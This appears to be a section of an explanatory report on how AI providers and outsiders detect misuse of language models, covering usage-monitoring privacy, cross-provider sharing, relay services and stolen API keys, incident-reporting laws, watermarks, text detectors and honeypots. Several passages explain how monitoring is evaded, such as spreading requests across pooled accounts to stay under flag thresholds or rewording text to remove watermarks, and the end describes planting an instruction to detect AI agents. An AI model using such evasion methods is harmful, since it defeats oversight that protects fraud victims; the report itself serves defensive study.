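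Some customers have agreements under which the provider does not keep their data. Anthropic leaves certain trusted organisations with such agreements out of Clio, even when it is looking for misuse. ConductAtlas lists a post by OpenAI from 19 August 2026 about offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this. The provider then relies mostly on checks made while the model is answering, and on choosing its customers well.

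Companies' statements to users about monitoring can also be easy to misread. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells customers that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific person's behaviour. This applies when Clio is used to study general patterns, but not to the safety runs, which are meant to find particular accounts.

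Even general summaries carry some risk if a company publishes them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how, in 2026, the company renamed the research tool to Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups use it to study Claude's users. The groups chose their own questions but saw only summaries, with each study covering about 250,000 conversations. When a summary revealed misuse, Anthropic passed the finding to its safeguards team. It shared most of these findings with the researchers too, but withheld descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards.

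Anthropic asked a privacy group at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the summaries. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team had two weeks and could not identify anyone. It linked one summary to a well-known open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require more users per group.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, dispute that this audit is conclusive. They attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn the medical history in up to 65% of these conversations, and was almost never wrong when confident. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and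 colleagues reply that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today.

A stricter method already exists. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a Google project that Kairouz also worked on, built a summarising system with differential privacy, which is a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes:

*chance of a result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ*

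The protection is stronger when ε and δ are smaller. With ε at about 0.69 and δ at zero, including someone's conversation can at most double the chance of any published result. Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it forms groups and counts keywords. A language model then writes each summary from the most common keywords, without reading the conversations. Clio offers no such guarantee, because it relies on language models to follow instructions to leave out private details.

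The guarantee makes the summaries less detailed, because they are made from keywords. An analyst might learn that many people ask about invoices without learning that they all use the same wording. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so someone with hundreds of conversations gets weaker protection. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers could use such summaries to discover that people are breaking their rules. But the system hides the effect of each conversation, including a fraudster's, so a provider still has to go back to the individual records to find out who is doing it.

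## Linking misuse across providers

A provider's records cover only what people do on its own service. Suppose the fraudster with the overdue invoices writes the emails with Claude and builds the fake payment page with ChatGPT. Anthropic's records contain some polite reminders, and OpenAI's contain the code for a web page that takes card details. Neither looks suspicious on its own, and only someone who compares the two can see that they belong to the same fraud.

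Many threat actors use several models, so providers face this problem in practice. In October 2025, Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how someone uses a particular model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*.

### Recognising someone on a second service

To link accounts at two companies, investigators need a detail that appears in both companies' records. Security researchers call such details indicators, and some are more reliable than others.

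| Indicator | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Links accounts that connect from the same place | Thousands of people may share one VPN server |
| Email address or phone number | Often points to one account holder | People can easily get new ones |
| Payment card | Links accounts with the same payer | The payer may be a reseller or a thief |
| Domain of a phishing page or fake news site | Can appear in requests to several models | A firm for hire may run sites for many clients |
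| Unusual wording, such as a slogan or a long prompt | Survives a change of account | Other people may have copied it |

The best indicator in the invoice fraud is probably the payment page's domain, because it appears in both the emails and the code. Anthropic could pass it to OpenAI without naming anyone, and OpenAI could search its own records for it.

Weak indicators become useful when combined. If 5,000 of OpenAI's customers use the same VPN server as the fraudster, and one customer in 1,000 has asked for a payment page like this one, about five customers will match both details, provided the two are unrelated.

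Threat actors can change their addresses and domains, but they often keep their methods. Companies can compare methods more easily if they use the same names for them. MITRE maintains the ATT&CK list, which Anthropic used to classify its banned hackers, and ATLAS, a list of ways to attack or abuse AI systems. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group sorted the activity it had seen into ATLAS entries, including one for services that relay requests to AI models and one for creating accounts. Many unrelated groups use the same methods, so a shared ATLAS entry is poor evidence that two companies are dealing with the same people.

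In October 2025, OpenAI confirmed one match between its cases and Anthropic's. Both companies had reported the actor behind A2Z, whom OpenAI had banned in 2024. Axios took this as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools.

The match does not show when the actor started using Claude. If the actor switched to Claude after OpenAI's ban, an early warning from OpenAI might have helped Anthropic catch the actor sooner. If the actor had used both models all along, the ban stopped only part of the operation. OpenAI's public confirmation came at least nine months after its ban, though the companies may have exchanged information privately before then.

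### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies also need a way to pass indicators to each other. The main channel between large American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025, the Forum reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

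The agreement covers three types of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines as follows:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model's safety or security, including ways of getting past its safeguards
- **Threats:** attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of the people behind them
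- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models or preparing for incidents, and only to improve safety and security.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information about security weaknesses, collections of techniques for bypassing safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. In May, the Forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. These updates are good evidence that companies share knowledge about safeguards. They give no number of warnings, matched accounts or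 bans, so they are weak evidence that companies regularly trace the same people across services.

The definition of a threat may be part of the reason, because it concerns attacks on the models themselves. A scammer who asks for ordinary emails from an ordinary account and someone who uses a chatbot to write propaganda do not clearly fit. The Frontier Model Forum deliberately chose a narrow scope so that members would receive information they could act on. This seems sensible for rare and extreme risks, but it appears to leave out most of the scams and influence operations in the providers' threat reports. Companies can still warn each other directly, as Anthropic did in the dating-app and biology cases.

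The network is also limited by the Forum's membership, since its six members do not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but a threat actor who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek's own service, or to a downloaded model, is outside this network.

The companies do seem to cooperate against distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. A company that wants to copy a model can spread its requests over several providers, so sharing information should help. The companies also lose money when a competitor copies their models, so they have a stronger motive to cooperate against distillation than against a scammer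 who pays for an account.

### Government channels

Banks, electricity companies and other industries have long shared warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office responsible for setting it up. In February 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that government and industry were still discussing the centre. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), did not know when it would be ready.

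The government moved faster on software flaws. In July, the White House (2026) launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of vulnerabilities and helps companies fix the most urgent ones. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the clearinghouse brings AI developers, including some that make open-source models, together with essential services such as hospitals and banks. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in hospital software, GOLD EAGLE could help the hospital repair it, but it was not set up to tell other AI companies about the criminal's accounts.

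The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of cyber threats with each other and with the government, and protects them when they do. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the government cannot use this information to take regulatory action against the company that shared it, and need not release it under freedom of information law. The Act also limits companies' legal liability for certain kinds of monitoring and sharing, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

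These protections may lapse, because in September 2026 Congress extended the Act only until 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries wanted it to continue until 2035. Even if Congress agrees, the Act will still be about cybersecurity. An AI company could probably rely on it to share details of a phishing campaign, but relying on it to share details of a fake news site would be riskier.

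### Pooled accounts

All these channels depend on the provider knowing which customer sent a request. Intermediaries can make this impossible. Many are legitimate services that let a business reach several companies' models through a single connection, but threat actors use similar software to hide.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked hacking group that mainly attacks governments in South and Southeast Asia. The hackers used relay software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that several people could share them and split the cost. Another group linked to China tried to use a publicly available program that signs up for paid accounts automatically. A ban does little to hinder a threat actor with a steady supply of new accounts.

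Pooling can defeat the methods that providers use on their own services. For example, a hacker might make 30 suspicious requests through a relay that has ten accounts at each of three providers. If the relay sends one request through each account, each account gets one flag. If the providers investigate only accounts with at least three flags, none of them will investigate. A provider that recognised its ten accounts as a group would see ten flags, and three providers that compared their groups would see all 30.

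Pooling can also mislead investigators into treating several people as one. A single account in the pool may carry a student's homework, a programmer's questions and a hacker's requests. Banning that account cuts off all three people.

### Stolen access

Some threat actors use other people's accounts. In March 2026 a criminal group claimed to have compromised several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects software to models from different companies. The group planted code that stole login details. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the attack could expose many customers' API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense.

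Security researchers call the use of stolen model access "LLMjacking". *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026) reported fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for the stolen login details. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) put the cost at up to $1 million for some businesses, and *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported that charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and the thefts involved several cloud and model providers.

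These figures come from cases that Google's security company Mandiant helped investigate. A business is more likely to call in investigators after a large loss, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

Thieves use stolen access to run their own work and to set up relay services, as TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* explains. A fraudster who subscribes to such a service may unknowingly send requests through a retailer's account. The provider sees a well-established customer with a valid payment method. If it bans the account, it punishes the victim, and the relay can switch to another stolen key.

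### Identifiers, network signals and customer checks

Providers have three main ways to see past an intermediary, and each works best against a different kind.

**End-user identifiers** work when the intermediary is honest. OpenAI's safety identifiers, for example, are made by hashing, a scrambling method that always turns the same email address or username into the same code. In principle, two providers could therefore find a shared user by comparing codes, without exchanging email addresses.

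Even one company's identifiers can be hard to link. OpenAI notes that they do not carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so a developer has to send the same one each time. For people who have not logged in, the developer can send only a session identifier, which does not link one visit to the next.

Hashing also hides less than it seems to. Someone with a list of email addresses can hash every one and look for matching codes. A company can prevent this by adding its own secret before hashing, but then its codes no longer match anyone else's. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection instead lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

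The operator of a criminal relay has no reason to send accurate identifiers, so **network signals** are more useful because they don't depend on the operator's cooperation. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers analyse data about the network infrastructure behind relay services, and says this helped it disrupt some of the activity it found. Providers can use these signals to link several accounts to one pool, but are less likely to learn which person in the pool sent a request. They also have to avoid blocking legitimate services that look similar.

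Customer checks, such as asking for a payment card or proof of identity, make automated sign-ups harder. Providers can be stricter with businesses that resell access, as OpenAI is in requiring approval for intermediaries. But the owner of a stolen account has already passed these checks, so stricter checks may make stolen accounts more valuable to criminals.

A sudden change in a customer's behaviour is probably a better warning of stolen access. If a retailer that normally spends $200 a day suddenly spends $50,000, its provider should alert it within minutes. OpenAI advises customers to cancel an exposed key promptly and replace it. A spending limit would also cap the loss.

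### Estimating how many threat actors nobody caught

If providers could match threat actors reliably, they could also estimate how many they had missed. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Provider A bans 200 threat actors in a year, provider B bans 150, and 30 appear on both lists. A has therefore caught 30 of B's 150, or 20%. If A also caught 20% of all the threat actors, its 200 bans are a fifth of the total:

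*estimated total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000*

The two providers have banned 320 different actors (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 remain uncaught. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way: they catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many of the next catch are marked.

The method assumes that being caught by A does not change an actor's chance of being caught by B. This is doubtful, because people who use one model may be more likely to use the other, and only people who use both can end up on both lists. Suppose there are really 2,000 threat actors. If the two lists were unrelated, they would share about 15 names (200 × 150 / 2,000). If the tendency to use both models raises the overlap to 30, the formula still gives 1,000, half the true number.

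Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. Suppose the lists have 60 actors in common, but investigators recognise only 30 because the others used different names and relay services. The estimate would then be 1,000 instead of 500. Both errors are likely, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Information sharing between providers can also distort the estimate. Suppose A tells B about 20 actors that only A had banned, and B bans them too. B's list grows to 170 and the overlap to 50, so the estimate falls to 680, even though the number of threat actors has not changed. To avoid this, the providers would have to leave out bans that resulted from each other's warnings.

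They would also need to agree on what to count. If A treats a scam centre with 40 accounts as one actor and B treats it as 40, the formula won't give a valid estimate. A small overlap also makes the estimate very sensitive to chance, since 20 matches would have given 1,500 and 40 would have given 750.

People who use only downloaded models cannot appear on either list, so the estimate leaves them out. At best, it describes threat actors who use the two services. That would still be more informative than the number of bans alone.

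### Privacy and competition

Sharing information can spread a provider's mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a security researcher and the others copy the ban, the researcher loses access to every major model and may not know which company to appeal to. It is safer for providers to share the indicator and the reason for suspicion, and for each recipient to check its own records before it acts. Recipients should also delete old indicators, because internet addresses and phone numbers pass to new owners.

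European data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data. Preventing fraud can provide one, but a company must share only what is necessary and weigh its interest against the person's. Privacy is a much stronger objection to sharing evidence of influence operations than evidence of phishing. A phishing domain reveals little about anyone, but evidence of an influence operation often consists of political writing, and sharing it could expose the beliefs of people who have done nothing wrong.

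The Forum's members are rivals, so they may break competition law if they exchange commercial plans or agree on which customers to refuse. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep members' information sharing within competition law. However, in testimony to Congress in June 2026, its director, Chris Meserole, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

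This objection is strongest for distillation. A list of suspected copiers could protect safeguards, but it could also help six large companies shut out a small competitor. The 2015 Act exempts companies from competition law when they exchange signs of cyber threats, but the exemption may not cover information about someone who copies a model through ordinary paid accounts. The danger is smaller if the companies share only technical signs of copying and each decides alone whether to close an account.

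These are good reasons to limit what companies share and how they use it, but weaker reasons to share nothing. If companies share nothing, a fraudster can use two providers without either knowing what the other has seen.

### Public incident databases

Two public databases record harmful events involving AI. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds events in news articles. It separates incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it could have.

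Both include misuse, such as scams with cloned voices. They are useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm, but they can rarely link events to a provider, because victims and journalists usually don't know which model wrote a phishing email. They also depend on publicity, so if newspapers report less on voice-cloning scams, the number of entries may fall even if more people are being scammed.

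### What the law requires developers to report

Companies share information with each other continuously and mostly by choice, while reporting duties require a company to notify an authority after a particular event. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 create such duties for developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines.

| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
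|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Providers that signed its safety chapter | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same | California's Office of Emergency Services |
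| Deadline | Without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whether misuse counts | Yes, if it leads to serious harm | Yes, if it leads to serious harm | Only in extreme cases |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. The definition does not exclude deliberate misuse, so if a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital and a patient died, the provider would probably have to report it. The failed campaign against Sanae Takaichi would probably not qualify, because hardly anyone saw it.

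The code of practice gives providers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, so the duty is weak for open-weight models, whose developers may never find out.

SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for misuse. Its critical safety incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report would meet neither condition, because the known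 damage was far smaller and people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Another category covers the theft of a model's parameters, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

Neither law therefore requires companies to report ordinary scams, propaganda accounts or most bans, so Provider A could leave all 200 of its banned actors unreported. Reports under SB 53 are also exempt from California's public records law, although the state must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

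Wider reporting duties would produce more information, but not necessarily better information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions could lead to too many minor reports for authorities to handle. It also argues that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members would be subject to stricter rules, so they have an interest in this argument, but the risk is real for unconfirmed early warnings. A law could address it by requiring reports only of harm that a company has established, so that a tip from another provider would not trigger the duty by itself.

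On 12 November 2026 a US presidential task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes reported that the task force had not adopted any rules or new legal protections.

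## Detecting misuse from outside the provider

If a fraudster uses a downloaded model to write emails about overdue invoices, no model provider has a record of it. But the emails still reach the victims, the payment page runs on someone's server, and a bank account receives the money. Mail services, social platforms, security companies and the police can examine this evidence whichever model the fraudster used.

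An investigator may want to know whether someone used AI, which model they used, or who was responsible for the fraud. Few methods can establish all three.

| Method | Was AI used? | Which model? | Who was behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, a hidden pattern in the text | Yes, if the model adds one and enough of the text survives | Usually the developer | No, unless each customer has a separate key |
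| Statistical detector of machine-written text | Probably, with many errors on some models | Rarely | No |
| Style of malicious code | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Malware that calls a model | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, through the account |
| Decoy system | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Behaviour of social media accounts | No | No | Shows which accounts work together |

### How a watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a way to hide a pattern in a model's choice of words:

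1. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
2. The program raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, which makes green tokens more likely.
3. The model picks a token, and the program makes new lists for the next one.

The text reads normally. Anyone who knows the secret rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. A person who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens only about as often as chance predicts, so the detector tests for an excess:

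*z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))*

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The result, z, is the excess of green tokens in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of random variation.

In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the text has 36 tokens and the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary. About 9 tokens would be green by chance, but 28 are. The difference of 19, divided by a standard deviation of about 2.6, gives a z of about 7.3. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in a trillion times. They flag a text when z is above 4, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A text of this length would be flagged if it had at least 20 green tokens.

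With a green list of half the vocabulary, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts that were 200 tokens long. Most of the texts it missed were predictable. After "Barack", for example, a model will almost always write "Obama", even if the name isn't on the green list.

### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google uses a different watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. It picks each token through a tournament, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token in each round. The program draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, eight for a three-round tournament, and pairs them up. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, with ties settled at random, and the final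 winner becomes the next token.

Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, and only "grey" has a score of 1. In a tournament with one round and two candidates, "grey" wins unless the model draws "overcast" twice, so it wins 75% of the time. After different preceding words, "overcast" may have the higher score, so each word keeps its usual frequency over many sentences. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them. The average should be higher for marked text than for text written without the key.

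Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that new Claude models would carry a version of the same watermark.

Outsiders cannot measure how well either company's detector works. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, instead tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of texts without a watermark. It then caught 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On computer code it did little better than guessing, partly because code leaves the model few choices for each token. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

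These rates are far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported. Their watermark pushes the model harder towards particular words, and they used an older base model, whose word choices were probably less predictable. Dathathri and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback can make its choices more predictable, which leaves less room for a watermark. Deployed detectors may do better than Nemecek and colleagues' simple one. Even so, they would probably miss most malware and many phishing emails, since a short invoice reminder has fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words).

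### Different keys, missing marks and reworded text

Watermark detection works only on text from developers who use watermarks. Each detector also recognises only text marked with its own key, so Anthropic cannot use its key to identify text from Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues point out that providers have no shared detector. An investigator who doesn't know where an email came from would have to try each company's detector, and each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten detectors each flag 1% of human-written texts, independently of one another, a human-written text has almost a 10% chance of being flagged by at least one. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms, but the detectors would then miss more watermarked text.

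Open-weight models are even harder to cover. SynthID-Text adds its watermark as the model picks each word, so someone running a downloaded model can leave that step out. Researchers have also developed watermarks that a model learns in training, but anyone with the parameters can try to remove them by training the model further.

Rewording weakens a watermark because it replaces the marked words, but light editing does much less damage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens that are all green, when chance predicts 500. Even if someone who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way, 600 green tokens remain and z is still about 6.3. A complete rewrite leaves no watermark to detect, and Nemecek and colleagues report that translation removes it too. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, conclude that no strong watermark can withstand someone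 who keeps adapting the text to remove it.

A watermark match is also limited as evidence. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and contains no information about the user. Another provider could give each customer a separate key, so that the matching key would identify the customer. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody outside a company can check how it assigns its keys.

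It is difficult even to confirm that a model has a watermark without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran ten variations of a published test on Claude Fable and found no sign of a watermark, although Anthropic states that the model is marked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance because Fable had refused some prompts more often than others. By November, Anthropic also listed the older Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as marked. When Desyatirikov retested them, Sonnet 5 had acquired a similar pattern, but Haiku 4.5 had not.

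The redesigned test used nearly 5,000 of Fable's answers to specially written prompts, so it would not help a bank with one suspicious email. The bank would need access to the provider's detector. Anthropic limits access to its detector for now but plans to widen it, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

### The European duty to mark AI content

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that date, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026, so the duty now applies to both.

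Delbianco and colleagues note that the law requires the marks to be effective and robust only as far as technical feasibility, cost and the state of the art allow. A provider could therefore comply even if a determined fraudster can remove its watermark.

About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the requirements. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have committed to the part on marking. It names no Chinese developers, but its list is not complete.

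Watermarks should make it easier to recognise text from large commercial services. They will be less effective against deliberate misuse, because people can reword the text or run a model that doesn't add a watermark. A missing watermark is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Statistical detectors of machine-written text

Statistical detectors need no cooperation from the model's developer. They look for differences between human and machine writing, such as how much sentence length varies or which phrases recur. Most learn these differences from examples, so they may fail on text from models released later.

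*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, *Relational Over-Regularization* and *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (all 2026) tested this with detectors that had not been trained on any text from the models in the table.

| Study | New model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, first detector | GPT-5.2 | Missed 23.3% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | Missed 0.8% |
| The same study, second detector | GPT-5.2 | Missed 3.4% |
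| | DeepSeek V3.2 | Missed 3.5% |
| *Relational Over-Regularization* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% of all texts judged correctly |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 92.3% judged correctly |
| | GPT-5 | 68.9% judged correctly |
| *DeBERTa-Sentinel* | Claude | Missed none, but flagged 3.1% of human texts |

The same detector can work well on one developer's model and badly on another's. The graph-based detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* wrongly flagged only 0.66% of human texts. If half the test texts were human-written, its score of 68.9% on GPT-5 means it missed about 60% of the machine-written ones. The best rival method did no better on GPT-5, and several others performed close to chance on all three models.

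The perfect score on Claude text shows that a detector can sometimes work on text from a new model. But the human texts in that test all came from one collection of web pages, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the collection. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found evidence of this problem. One of its detectors scored 97 out of 100 on new texts from its training collection, but 67 on a different collection.

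*Detecting the Machine* (2026) also found that a new type of text can reduce a detector's accuracy more than a new model does. One detector trained on ChatGPT's answers worked well on answers from five small open models. Another detector's accuracy fell almost to chance on answers to a different set of questions.

Some people ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) had 15 language models judge texts from 15 models. The judges were right 76.5% of the time on average, but accuracy varied widely depending on which model judged and which wrote the text.

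Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would reveal little about misuse, because honest people use AI too. Suppose a mail service handles 10,000 invoice reminders, of which 100 are fraudulent. AI wrote 80 of the fraudulent ones and 40% (3,960) of the honest ones. About 2% of the AI-written reminders are then fraudulent, compared with 1% of all reminders. A new bank account or a false sender address would be much better evidence of fraud.

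### Naming the source model

The differences between models that make detectors unreliable could in principle help identify which model wrote a text. If GPT-5's sentences follow a different pattern from Claude's, a classifier can learn to tell them apart. But a classifier trained only on GPT, Claude and Gemini has to assign a text from Kimi to one of those three, unless its designers add "none of these" as an answer. Its designers also need new examples every time a developer changes a model.

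Distillation makes it harder to identify which model wrote a text, because a distilled model can pick up the original's phrasing. Even a correct identification can mislead an investigator. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude. If it did, a classifier that attributed the responses to Claude would have been correct, but an investigator who then asked Anthropic for the customer's account would have found Moonshot's.

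If a text has a watermark, a match is therefore stronger evidence of its source than writing style. Style may still help to group texts. If 50 fake reviews share rare phrases and stylistic patterns typical of an old model, they may come from one operation, though the phrases could also come from a popular prompt that many people have copied.

### Traces in malicious code

Code can contain similar traces. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the criminal zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login step on a popular administration tool. Its code had detailed help menus, many textbook-style explanatory notes, and an invented severity score. Security experts rate known flaws on a standard scale, but the software's maker did not yet know about this one, so it could not have had an official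 score.

Google had high confidence that the criminal had used an AI model, but did not believe it was Gemini. The program's style alone was not enough to identify the other model. Google can search its own records for signs that someone used Gemini, but an outsider who has only the program cannot.

Russia-linked hackers left clumsier traces in two malicious programs used against Ukrainian organisations. In CANFAIL, code comments described whole blocks as unused. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the hackers probably asked a model for harmless filler to hide the program's purpose, and that the model labelled the filler as unused. The other program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

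Coding style is useful evidence of AI use only when the user was careless. A hacker can delete the explanatory comments in a few minutes, and some human programmers write similar ones. Honest programmers also use AI routinely, so signs of AI in a program don't show that it is malicious.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware contacts a model while it runs, which leaves more direct evidence. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the instructions Gemini returns on where to tap or swipe. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google found in 2025, contains the key to a Gemini account and sends Gemini requests to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software will not recognise it.

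Misuse of open-weight models can also leave evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Russian state-backed group APT28 had used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator, but it queried a Qwen model for commands to collect documents. APT28 reached the model through the hosting company Hugging Face, so investigators could use the program to identify both the exact model and a company that could cut off the program's access.

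Investigators can trace an API key found in malware to an account, and from there to payment details or other malware that uses the same account. But PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, which lead to their owners rather than the attackers. Google disabled the accounts and other resources it linked to PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. However, PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini key remotely, so a ban may interrupt the program only briefly.

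Companies can look for malware's traffic to language models on their own networks. If a program presented as a photo editor requests system commands from a language model, the request is suspicious whichever model receives it. A connection to a model is weaker evidence on its own, since more and more ordinary software makes one. Malware that included a small open-weight model would not need a connection, but it would have to hide a very large file.

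### Decoy systems for AI attackers

Defenders can also attract attackers with a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks worth attacking but has no real users. Anyone who breaks in is probably an attacker or a security researcher, so the owner can record every command without sorting through ordinary activity.

The owner of a computer system can recognise an AI agent by leaving a written instruction that an ordinary attack script would ignore, such as a note asking visitors to run a harmless command. A person might follow the note too, but would need time to read it. A visitor that repeatedly understands and responds to new instructions within a second or two is probably a model.

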